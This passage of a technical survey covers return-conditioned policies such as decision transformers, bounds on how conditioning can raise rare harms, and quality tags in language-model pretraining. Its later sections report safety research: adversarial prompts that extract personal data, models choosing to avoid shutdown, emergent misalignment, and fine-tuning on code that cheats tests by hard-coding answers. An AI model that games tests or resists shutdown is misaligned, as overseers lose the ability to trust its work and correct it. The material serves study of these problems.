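3. Train the network to predict each action from the current return-to-go and situation and the last few steps (30 for most of the video games).
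4. To use the network, enter a target return and the starting situation. After each action, subtract the reward received from the target, and continue until the run ends.

If the user asks for a score of 6 and the first two actions earn 0 and 2, the remaining target is 4. In training, this number is what the demonstrator went on to earn, but in use it is a request that the run may not meet.

### What an ideal version would do

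With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training leads to the demonstrators' own action probabilities, given the situation s and the return-to-go R. By Bayes' theorem,

π(a | s, R) = P(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for requests that specify both a return and a safety cost. The policy starts from what the demonstrators usually do and raises the probability of actions that led to the requested return more often than average.

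Suppose 80% of couriers at a junction take the main road and 20% take a side street. Of those on the main road, 5% go on to deliver exactly 40 more parcels, compared with 40% of those on the side street. The share of all couriers who deliver exactly 40 more is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 12%. When asked for 40 more parcels, the ideal policy takes the side street with probability (0.2 × 0.4) / 0.12, or 67%. A program that maximised the chance of delivering exactly 40 more would always take the side street.

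In a predictable world, where each action in a given situation always has the same result, these steps add up to the conditioning described earlier. If action a earns reward r and leads to situation s′, then P(R | s, a) equals P(R − r | s′), which is the denominator in the next step's formula. When we multiply the factors along a run, everything cancels except the first denominator:

probability of the run = P(run) / P(R | s₁) if the run earns R, and 0 if it does not,

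where s₁ is the starting situation. This is P(x | C), with C meaning "the return is R", so the bound P(B)/P(C) carries over. (If chance affects the results, the factors no longer cancel, because the policy can copy a lucky demonstrator's actions but not the luck.) However, a return of exactly R is rarer than a return of at least R, so P(C) can be much smaller than a phrase like "the best tenth" suggests.

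The bound also assumes that the policy samples its actions. For robots, whose actions are continuous, such as forces, Chen and colleagues trained the network to minimise the squared error, which makes it output an average action instead of sampling one. If half the demonstrators swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the average action is to go straight into it.

### Shortest paths from random walks

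Chen and colleagues introduce their method with the task of finding the shortest path through a network of 20 nodes. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the walk reaches the goal, so the return is minus the length of the path. The model learned from these walks to produce paths close to the shortest possible.

In some cases a recorded walk contained the shortest path, and the model only had to pick it out. But 15.8% of the generated paths joined pieces of different walks. Suppose one walk goes from A to B, D, E and then the goal, and another goes from F to B and then the goal. A model that follows the first walk to B and the second from there gets from A to the goal in two steps, which no recorded walk does.

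The countdown in step 4 would not produce this path. The best recorded return from A is −4, which leaves a target of −3 at B, and the walk that earned −3 from B is the long one. For the puzzle, the model therefore chose a new target at every point. It predicted how likely each return was, then multiplied the probability of a path of k steps by a factor proportional to (11 − k)¹⁰. This multiplies the predicted odds of a one-step path over a six-step path by 1,024. Chen and colleagues did not use this factor in their other experiments, so the puzzle is weak evidence about what the standard method can do.

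Joining pieces of different runs can produce a result better than any recorded run, but each piece may be safe only in the run it came from. If one cleaner uses bleach and another uses ammonia, neither is in danger, but a policy that starts with the first routine and finishes with the second produces a toxic gas. For random walkers, who choose each step afresh, the joined path was always possible and the bound still covers it, whereas for people with settled habits, the path may be one that none of them would take.

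### The results of 2021

The first main test used four Atari games. The demonstrator was a program learning by trial and error, and the data were 1% of the steps it took, including its early, clumsy ones. In Breakout, the decision transformer scored 267.5, compared with 138.9 for plain cloning with the same network. It also did better in Pong and slightly better in Seaquest, but slightly worse in Qbert (15.4 against 17.3).

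The second test used simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs, on a scale where 100 is an expert policy. The paper gives averages of 74.7 for the decision transformer and 46.4 for plain cloning, although its individual scores put the second figure at 47.7. Averages for each kind of data, over three robots, show where the gain came from:

| Recorded runs | Plain cloning | Decision transformer |
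|---|---|---|
| from one mediocre policy | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| from a policy while it was learning | 22.9 | 62.0 |
| half from a mediocre policy, half from an expert | 58.7 | 100.8 |

When all the runs came from one mediocre policy, asking for a high score did not help on average. The method did well when the data contained both good and bad runs, which suggests that it was selecting the good runs to imitate.

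To check this, Chen and colleagues compared it with percentile cloning, which throws away all but the best-scoring part of the data and imitates the rest:

| Data | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots (eight datasets) | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 56.1 |
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 106.1 |

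(The decision transformer's individual scores on the eight robot datasets average 54.9, not 56.1.) With plenty of data, imitating the best tenth of runs works about as well as asking for a high score. In the video games, where data were scarce, discarding runs hurt performance badly. The decision transformer could learn how the game works from the bad runs and still aim for the good ones. It also removes the need to find the right percentage of runs to imitate by trial and error.

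In a third test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room and reach a door two rooms later. Random moves succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 runs of random moves, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, and cloning only the successful runs gave 95.1%. Success became about 30 times as common, close to the maximum of 1/0.031, or 32. A harm that accompanied every success would have become more common by the same factor.

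### Targets above the best score on record

These results show that a policy can do far better than its demonstrators' average. The paper also claims that the decision transformer can sometimes extrapolate, since in some games, such as Seaquest, one can prompt it with a higher return than any in the data.

The published scores do not establish whether the decision transformer outperformed the best run in its data. Its Breakout score of 267.5, which looks superhuman, corresponds to 76.9 points in the game, while the best run in the data scored about 90. In Pong, it averaged 17.1 points, and the best recorded run scored about 20. For Seaquest, the paper lists a target of 1,450 and describes it as about five times the best return in the data, which would put that return at about 290. The decision transformer averaged 1,129, far above 290, but plain cloning averaged 969, and a plain imitator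 is unlikely to average three times the demonstrators' best run. The same comparison gives an even stranger result for Qbert. The listed maximum returns and the game scores most likely use different scales.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer case. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or speeding. A decision transformer with an added cost target scored 100.7, just above the 100 assigned to the best run in the data. Its cost was almost 12 times the limit, even though the user had asked for a low cost as well as a high reward.

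### When the score does not follow the request

A return-conditioned policy should also earn less when the user asks for less. This matters for safety, because a modest request is one way to stay close to ordinary behaviour. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found that the original model often ignores the requested return. With a simulated four-legged robot, it earned much more than requested at every target they tried. The return-to-go influenced the network's choice of action much less than the situations did. They redesigned the network so that the requested return feeds directly into its processing of situations and actions. This reduced the average gap between requested and actual returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games.

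Other recent work adds a value model, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, use one to check the order of the policy's responses. During training, they raise or lower the requested return by a random amount and compare the two actions that the policy proposes. If the value model rates the action for the higher request below the other one, the policy incurs a penalty. If the order is right, it doesn't. They measured scores and errors on nine robot datasets, with requests ranging from very low to very high returns:

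| Method | Average score when asked for a high return | Typical gap between request and result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT (earlier value-based method) | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS (earlier value-based method) | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Yang and Zhang's method | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS use a value model to push the policy towards high-value actions, whatever score the user requests. Both methods scored higher but followed the request less well.

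*Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also uses value models when choosing actions. The policy proposes one action for each of several target returns, predicts five steps ahead for each, and takes the action with the highest estimated value. Together with changes to the training, this raised the average on the nine robot datasets from 76.2 to 84.1. Choosing actions this way resembles best-of-n sampling at every step. With m proposals, each choice can make an action up to m times its average probability across the targets, and these factors multiply over the run.

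Value models make the method work better, but they also reintroduce optimisation. In 2021 Chen and colleagues listed the absence of a value model as an advantage, because a system that optimises a learned estimate may exploit the estimate's errors. Yang and Zhang prove that, if the data cover all possible actions, their policy approaches always choosing the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. In that limit, neither the demonstrators' habits nor the factor 1/P(C) restrains the policy. For moderate requests, Yang and Zhang's method may well be safer, since it is much more likely to deliver a moderate result.

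### Asking for high reward and low cost

If the records also show how much harm each run did, the user can request a high return and low harm together. The policy then receives both numbers and reduces each one as the run accumulates reward and harm. In a predictable world, an exact imitator produces only runs with the requested amount of recorded harm.

In practice, the simple version works poorly. Liu and colleagues tried it on five tasks with simulated cars, drones and walking robots. Costs exceeded the limit in all five and averaged 4.42 times the limit. Cloning only the safe runs kept costs to 0.39 of the limit, but reduced the average reward from 86 to 71.

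One reason is that the user wants to maximise the return and keep the cost below a limit, but training teaches the network only to match both numbers. If the user asks for a combination that never occurs in the data, training does not teach the network which number to prioritise.

Such combinations are easy to request by accident. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs score highly and 500 have a low cost. If the two were independent, about 50 runs would have both. If high scores usually come from cutting corners, there might be only two. Bai and colleagues bound the gap between the requested and the average actual return by a constant times

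ε · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the chance at each step that the world does something unexpected, and α is the smallest share of the demonstrators' runs, from any starting situation, that match the request in both respects. For α = 0.1 the middle factor is 12, and for two runs in 1,000 it is 502. They state a similar inequality for cost, but as printed it limits only how far the cost can fall below the request. A safety guarantee would have to limit how far the cost can exceed it.

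They also removed the highest-scoring runs from five datasets to test how a scarcity of such runs affects the policy. Without the best 20%, the cost of a policy conditioned on return and cost rose in all five tasks but stayed within the limit. Without the best 40%, it reached 1.64 times the limit in one task, up from 0.04 with the full data. In two of the other tasks, the cost fell again as more runs were removed.

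Liu and colleagues add relabelled runs to the data to handle conflicts between the requested reward and cost. For example, a user might ask for a reward of 90 at a cost of 10 when the best recorded run within that cost earned 70. They add a copy of that run with the label "reward 90, cost 10", so the network learns to answer an impossible request with the best safe run available. They also have the policy sample its actions instead of outputting a single one. With both changes, the average cost was 0.72 times the limit, with a reward of 83. The average cost was 1.54 times the limit without the relabelled runs and 4.55 times the limit without the sampling.

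Bai and colleagues also give more weight in training to runs with high reward and low cost, and they add a value model and a penalty for expected cost. The penalty grows while the estimated cost is above a reference level and shrinks while it is below. On 34 tasks, their method exceeded the cost limit in five, compared with 11 for Liu and colleagues' method.

Unlike exact imitation, these measures protect only against harms that someone thought to record. If only two runs in 1,000 satisfy both conditions, an unrecorded harm can be up to 500 times as common as it was in the demonstrators' runs.

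## Luck and rare scores

Limits such as that factor of 500 assume a predictable world. Where chance affects the outcome, some high scores are due to luck. A policy cannot copy luck, so it may score much lower than the user asked for. Its probability of causing harm may also be far higher than P(B)/P(C).

### Asking for a lottery win

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give an example with a single decision between two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1 − ε. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The demonstrators choose each action half the time.

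Let ε be 0.01, so that the safe action pays 0.99, and suppose the user asks for 1, the highest score on record. Every run that earned 1 was a lottery win, so Bayes' theorem gives the safe action a probability of

0.5 × 0 / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.

The policy always buys the ticket and earns 0.01 on average, while plain imitation earns 0.50. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

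Here the user could have asked for 0.99 instead, but sometimes no request reliably produces the good action. Suppose a good action scores 1 with probability 0.99, but the demonstrators choose it only 1% of the time. The rest of the time they choose a bad action that scores 1 with probability 0.01. The two actions produce equally many scores of 1, so a policy asked for 1 picks each half the time. It scores 0.5 on average, which is much better than the demonstrators' 0.02 but only about half the good action's average.

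Asking for "at least" some score has a similar problem, because a high threshold can favour volatile actions over good ones. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, imagines 100 slot machines that demonstrators play equally often. One reliably pays around 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly pay close to 0 or close to 1. If those 99 have a typical payout distribution from the range Russo uses, asking for more than 0.8 raises the reliable machine's share of plays from 1% to 3%. Asking for more than 0.99 cuts its share to about 0.2%, because each erratic machine pays that much four times as often as the reliable one.

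### How large the shortfall can be

Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues limits the damage. With unlimited data, and a target that counts down as rewards come in,

requested return − average return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

This has the same form as the bound for return and cost in the previous section. H is again the number of steps, each of which earns between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest chance of a surprise at any step. The coverage, α, is now the share of the demonstrators' runs that earn the requested return, measured from the starting situation where that share is smallest.

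If ε is zero, there is no shortfall, however rare the requested score. Otherwise, the guarantee weakens as the score gets rarer. In a run of 100 steps with a surprise on one step in 10,000, the shortfall is at most 12 points out of a possible 100 if a tenth of the demonstrators' runs earn the requested score. If only one run in 1,000 earns it, the formula gives 1,002 points, which is more than any run can earn, so it guarantees nothing.

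The lottery's coverage α is 0.005, so ε/α is 2, and the actual shortfall is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The theorem's dependence on ε/α is therefore tight up to a constant factor. The example has only one step, so it does not show whether the factor H² is necessary.

### Scores too rare to learn from

With limited data, rare scores cause problems even in a perfectly predictable world. In another example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a fork leads to two roads, which the demonstrators take equally often. On the good road, each right choice earns a point, but they make the right choice only one time in ten. On the poor road, each right choice earns half a point, and they make it half the time. The chance of scoring k points is then roughly proportional to 0.1ᵏ on the good road and 0.25ᵏ on the poor one.

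A policy conditioned on a score of 3 therefore takes the good road only 6% of the time. Only a score above H/2 identifies the good road, because no run on the poor road can score that high. The chance of such a score is at most 10^(−H/2), so the records must include on the order of 10^(H/2) runs to contain one. For H = 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. A method that estimates the value of each choice separately needs only enough examples of each choice.

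Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw the same weakness in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. When they surrounded the goal with a ring of negative reward, almost no recorded random walk had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. The policies did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal.

As the shortest-path puzzle showed, a policy given a target that counts down can also fail to join good pieces of different runs. Suppose some recorded runs start at A. Half of them go to B, where they all take a wrong turn, and every run from A scores 0. Other runs start at B, take the right turn and score 1. The records contain both halves of a successful route from A, but no run from A scores 1, so the policy has no example to imitate at A when the target is 1. When the target is 0, the policy goes to B half the time, but the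 target is still 0 there, so it takes the wrong turn.

In simulations of this kind, a simple network given only the current situation could join the pieces when ordinary imitation already led to the junction. The decision transformer could not, because it was also given the earlier steps and kept following the runs that began the same way. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) adjusts the length of the history, shortening it after a poor stretch so that the network can switch to a better run.

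### What bad luck does to the safety bound

These papers are about performance, not rare harms, so the following derivation is an inference from their formulas. Let C be the requested result. At each step, the ideal policy multiplies the demonstrators' probability of action a in situation s by P(C | s, a) / P(C | s). Over two steps, the factors multiply to

[ P(C | s₁, a₁) / P(C | s₁) ] × [ P(C | s₂, a₂) / P(C | s₂) ],

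which we can rearrange as

[ 1 / P(C | s₁) ] × [ P(C | s₁, a₁) / P(C | s₂) ] × P(C | s₂, a₂).

In a predictable world, taking a₁ in s₁ always leads to s₂, so the middle factor is 1. The last factor is at most 1, so the whole product is at most 1/P(C), as before. When outcomes depend on chance, s₂ may be an unlucky result from which the demonstrators rarely succeeded. P(C | s₂) is then much smaller than P(C | s₁, a₁), and the middle factor has no fixed upper limit.

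Suppose a courier firm asks for shifts in which every parcel arrives by noon. All couriers start on the ring road. Half the time it is clear, and they all finish by noon. The other half it is jammed, and the only way to finish by noon is to drive along the pavement, which one courier in 1,000 does. Then:

- the share of shifts that satisfy the request is P(C) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005;
- the demonstrators' rate of pavement driving is P(B) = 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005;
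- the bound for a predictable world is P(B)/P(C), or about 0.1%.

In a jam, the policy drives along the pavement with probability 0.001 × 1 / 0.001 = 1. It therefore does so in 50% of all shifts, which is 1,000 times the demonstrators' rate and about 500 times the bound. The formula agrees:

(1/0.5005) × (0.5005/0.001) × 1 = 1,000.

The request was modest, since half of all shifts satisfy it. Only one in 1,001 of the shifts that finished by noon used the pavement, but the others had a clear road, which the policy cannot control. Every punctual shift in a jam used the pavement, so discarding the late shifts and imitating the rest would give the same policy.

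A weaker limit still holds at each step. The policy's probability of an action is at most the demonstrators' probability divided by P(C | s), the current chance of success. This suggests dropping the request as a precaution when that chance becomes small. A program that returned to plain imitation in a traffic jam would use the pavement one time in 1,000.

The problem does not affect every use of conditioning. Russo points out that text generation is predictable in the relevant sense, since adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. The original bound still holds for an ideal model that writes an essay by itself. It need not hold when the model talks to a person or runs software, because their responses can introduce chance.

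Russo's general view of conditioning is more favourable. Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the chance of success when success is a yes-or-no measure. The conditioned policy also maximises an estimate of the improvement within a limit on χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in the probability of each action. Russo therefore calls conditioning conservative, and says that it fails by hardly changing the policy. For example, if two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better one.

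The courier example satisfies this theorem, since the policy's success rate rises from 50% to 100%. But the limit on divergence applies to an average, which weights each situation by how often it occurs in successful runs. The divergence in a jam is 999, and only one in 1,001 successful shifts has a jam, so jams add about 1 to the average. When the policy is in use, however, half of all shifts have a jam. The guarantee of caution protects only the score, so harm that the score ignores can still increase enormously.

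### Separating luck from skill

One remedy is to change the label. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a policy trained this way can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run met the goal gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. "Finished by noon" fails this test because a run that finished by noon is more likely to have had a clear road.

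Their method, ESPER, has three steps:

1. Sort the runs into clusters that help to predict the demonstrator's actions but don't help to predict how the world responds to them.
2. Label each run with the average return of its cluster.
3. Train a policy to imitate the actions given this label, and ask it for a high average.

Paster and colleagues compared it with a decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns cautious estimates of the value of each action. The tasks were a gambling game, Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes fails to block, and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The best possible average is 1 in each:

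| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

According to the paper's text, return conditioning achieves no more than 0.2 in Connect Four. In a test of how much data each method needed, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million recorded steps did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested return. However, ESPER depends on a good model of how the world responds, and its clusters can vary between training runs.

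Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the return with a learned label constrained to contain no information about future rewards or situations beyond what the history and the chosen action already give. To use the policy, they sample several labels, estimate the average return for each and pick the label with the highest estimate. They prove that, with perfect training, this estimate equals the average return the policy earns.

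Yang and colleagues tested their method on the problem above, in which demonstrators rarely choose the good action. Return conditioning chose between the two actions at random, while their method came close to the best possible result. On a simulated frozen lake where the agent often slips, their method still worked when 70% of the recorded actions were random, whereas the decision transformer did little better than plain imitation. They say that their method does not solve the problem of joining pieces of runs.

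Their proof also shows that the policy's runs have the same distribution as the recorded runs with that label. This restores the bound on harm, with P(C) now the share of runs that carry the label. In the courier example, the label cannot contain information about whether there is a jam, so it can only separate couriers who would wait from those who would use the pavement. The pavement label has a share of 0.001, so the bound becomes 0.0005/0.001, or 50%, which is exactly the rate of harm. The remedy makes the request no safer, but it does show that the request selects one courier in 1,000, not one in two. Sampling only a few labels limits the danger. If the firm draws ten labels in proportion to their frequency and picks the best, the rate of harm is at most ten times the demonstrators', or 0.5%.

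For returns between 0 and 1, Russo suggests a simpler label that marks each run as a success with probability equal to its return. In the lottery, the safe action then succeeds 99% of the time and the ticket 1%, so the conditioned policy chooses the safe action 99% of the time. This restores the guarantee that conditioning does not lower the average return.

### Cautious answers and value estimates

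Other remedies deal with scores that are missing from the records. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simple return-conditioned network could do much worse when they asked for more than the best recorded score. The decision transformer was less affected, apparently because its actions can be independent of the requested score. When they changed its input to remove this independence, it failed in the same way.

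The proposed solution is to take the best recorded runs, typically the top 5%, raise their labels to at least the highest return in the data, and train the network to repeat the recorded actions. High-scoring runs also get more weight in training. Together, these changes improved the simple network's results on simulated robots by 18% and the decision transformer's by 8%. When asked for an impossible return, the policy now behaves roughly like the best recorded runs instead of responding arbitrarily. But it still imitates those runs even if their high scores came from luck.

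Value estimates can restore the ability to join pieces. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) uses CQL to estimate how much reward can follow each situation. Working backwards through each run, the method replaces the recorded return-to-go wherever the estimate is higher, then trains a decision transformer on the new labels. In the example with A and B, a run that reached B and then took the wrong turn now gets credit for reaching B. Trained on records of random walks on a small grid, the ordinary decision transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the combined method 42.2.

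This method does not solve the problem of luck, because it only raises labels. A winning lottery ticket keeps its label of 1, so a policy conditioned on 1 still gambles. Zheng and colleagues instead use value estimates to weight each recorded action in training, which should favour actions that are good on average. But they tested this mainly on D4RL, whose tasks Paster and colleagues describe as largely predictable, so the results are weak evidence that the weighting handles luck.

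An opponent's mistakes can inflate the recorded scores. One way to handle this is to label each action with its worst-case return. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025), these labels are accurate only if everything apart from the opponent is predictable.

Better value estimates do not restore the limit on harm. In the courier example, even a perfect estimate of the chance of finishing by noon is higher for the pavement.

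## Quality and preference tags in pretraining

Chance does not weaken the bound P(B)/P(C) for an ideal language model that writes by itself. But web text rarely comes with a score, so developers who want to ask a model for good text must first label the web text. They can do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

An early example is CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues published in 2019. They put a control code in front of each training document, naming a property such as its style, and users could later ask for that property by typing the code. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the same idea to steer models away from text that people would not want them to imitate. Their method, conditional training, has five steps:

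1. An automatic scorer rates every sentence of the training text, or every line if the text is computer code.
2. A special "good" token goes in front of each sentence that reaches a chosen threshold, and a "bad" token in front of each one that does not.
3. A random 1% of sentences get no tag, so that the model also sees ordinary text.
4. The model trains as usual, by predicting the next token.
5. To use the model, start with "good" and let it continue, with the probability of "bad" set to zero.

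CTRL's codes applied to whole documents, but tagging each sentence worked substantially better. In a thesis that includes this work, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the result as a direct approximation of

P(text | good) = P(text) · P(good | text) / P(good).

If the scorer always gives the same text the same tag, P(good | text) is 1 or 0, and this is the conditioning formula from the start of the report.

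### Results on three tasks

Korbak and colleagues trained small networks of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They tried to avoid offensive text, personal data such as names and phone numbers, and breaches of Python's official style guide. A toxic-comment classifier scored text for offensiveness, and a detection program counted instances of personal data.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares conditional training with standard pretraining and four other methods. Filtering discards the documents with the lowest average scores and trains on the rest several times. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring sentences. The other two are forms of weighted imitation, which gives higher-scoring sentences more weight.

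The classifier's average toxicity score was 1.41% for samples from the standard model and 0.11% for samples from the conditional model. The researchers used KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, as a rough measure of general ability. In all three tasks, no other way of using the scores beat conditional training on both misbehaviour and divergence. Weighted imitation reduced misbehaviour only slightly, and it reduced general ability a good deal.

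The conditional model was also slightly better than the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage. It was worse at programming problems, where filtering and weighted imitation did as well or better, and its samples were less varied.

Models produced less personal data when tags were introduced earlier in training. A model trained with tags throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal data per character, compared with 0.0018 when tags appeared only in the second half of training and 0.0023 when they appeared only in about the last tenth.

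To test the models against an adversary, Korbak and colleagues had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts that might provoke bad output. It did this for ten rounds, building on the prompts that had worked best so far. For toxicity and personal data, the conditional model's average score was up to ten times better than the standard model's, although both kept getting worse with each round. The single most effective prompts give a less favourable picture:

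| Task | Standard model | Conditional model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (probability) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data (items per character) | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style (breaches per character) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

In two of the three tasks, the best attack did more damage to the conditional model. For personal data, the best attack was a list of email addresses placed after the "good" tag. A plausible explanation is that this combination hardly ever occurs in training, since sentences containing an address are tagged "bad".

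### Tagging compared with filtering

If each document had a single tag, an ideal model prompted with the tag "good" would have the same output distribution, P(text | good), as an ideal model trained only on the good documents. Real models differ because their data are limited. A model trained on filtered data learns nothing from the discarded text, whereas a tagged model can learn grammar, facts and programming from that text while associating it with the "bad" tag. Tagging had the same advantage in the video games when good runs were scarce. In the experiments by Korbak and colleagues, filtering was the best or second-best method for avoiding unwanted text, but it reduced general ability more than any other method in two of the three tasks.

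Removing bad text can even make a model less safe. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on web text with harm scores from 0 to 5. All the models then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which they complied with almost none. The researchers next trained them a little further on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

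| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| only the safest text | 43.8% |
| safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| the same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| the same, plus texts on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it.

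Their full method also tags harmful passages by inserting a warning token at random positions, making up about 5% of each passage. When the model writes, a search program considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token. The full method reduced compliance to 8.4%. When the researchers introduced the tag only while teaching the model to follow instructions, compliance was about 30%. They take this as evidence for tagging early, but the comparison model had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten texts and refusals. The fall from 20.0% to 8.4% is a better estimate of what the tag and the search add.

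Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared filtering with adding good examples. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the data said about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly. The models then answered 4,174 questions as an AI assistant, choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written synthetic documents for some of these situations but not for others. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

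| Pretraining data | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Here filtering did help, but adding good examples helped much more. Since guessing would give 50%, the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence of a tendency towards misalignment. The fall to 9% is much clearer, and the results on new situations show that the model had not just memorised answers.

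These documents have no tags, so the words "AI assistant" in the prompt act as the condition. The new documents change what usually follows those words. In effect, Tice and colleagues changed who the demonstrators are instead of selecting among them, so the bound starts from a lower P(B), although the demonstrators are now partly fictional. The method reduced average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. It did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics.

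### Web addresses as tags

Developers can also use labels that the data already have, such as web addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that puts the name of its website before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The researchers ran each setting only once, but they also saw gains with three other model sizes and two other collections of text. A test that replaced the addresses with meaningless codes indicated that the addresses help mainly by showing which documents belong together.

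The final stage without addresses is necessary. On one set of difficult science questions, a model trained with addresses throughout scored 28.8% when prompted without one, while the ordinary model scored 42.7%.

The addresses also let a user ask for a certain kind of text. On questions about everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made toxic text several times rarer than in ordinary generation. Invented addresses can also work if they resemble real ones.

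Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied a drawback of such labels with artificial languages. They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each the result of five choices between two sets of rules. In half of the training strings, labels in front revealed some or all of these choices. The models then had to complete strings without any labels. The table gives the share of grammatical completions:

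| Labels in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| three of the five choices | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| all five choices | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model trained with labels apparently gets less practice at inferring the grammar from the string. It needs a longer prompt to compensate, even though half of its training strings had no labels. This suggests that a user who omits a quality tag may get something worse than plain imitation, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

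### Instructions that explain bad examples

Another approach, inoculation prompting, labels only the bad examples. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, may teach it both a useful skill and a bad habit from the same examples. Developers put an instruction to show the bad habit before these examples during training, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

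Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on such data, the model answers questions on other topics in Spanish and capitals too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

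The method also works against emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it express hostility to people in answers about other subjects. Putting the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the code during fine-tuning made this happen much less, although the model still wrote insecure code.

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Consistent with this, the instruction has to describe the habit. A similar instruction about writing code, which did not mention errors, had no effect. Instructions whose meaning depended on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

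In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programs that pass a visible test by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training prompts asked for cheating, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than after ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than before fine-tuning.

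Instructions that most strongly brought out a habit beforehand also tended to be the best at preventing it, but small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

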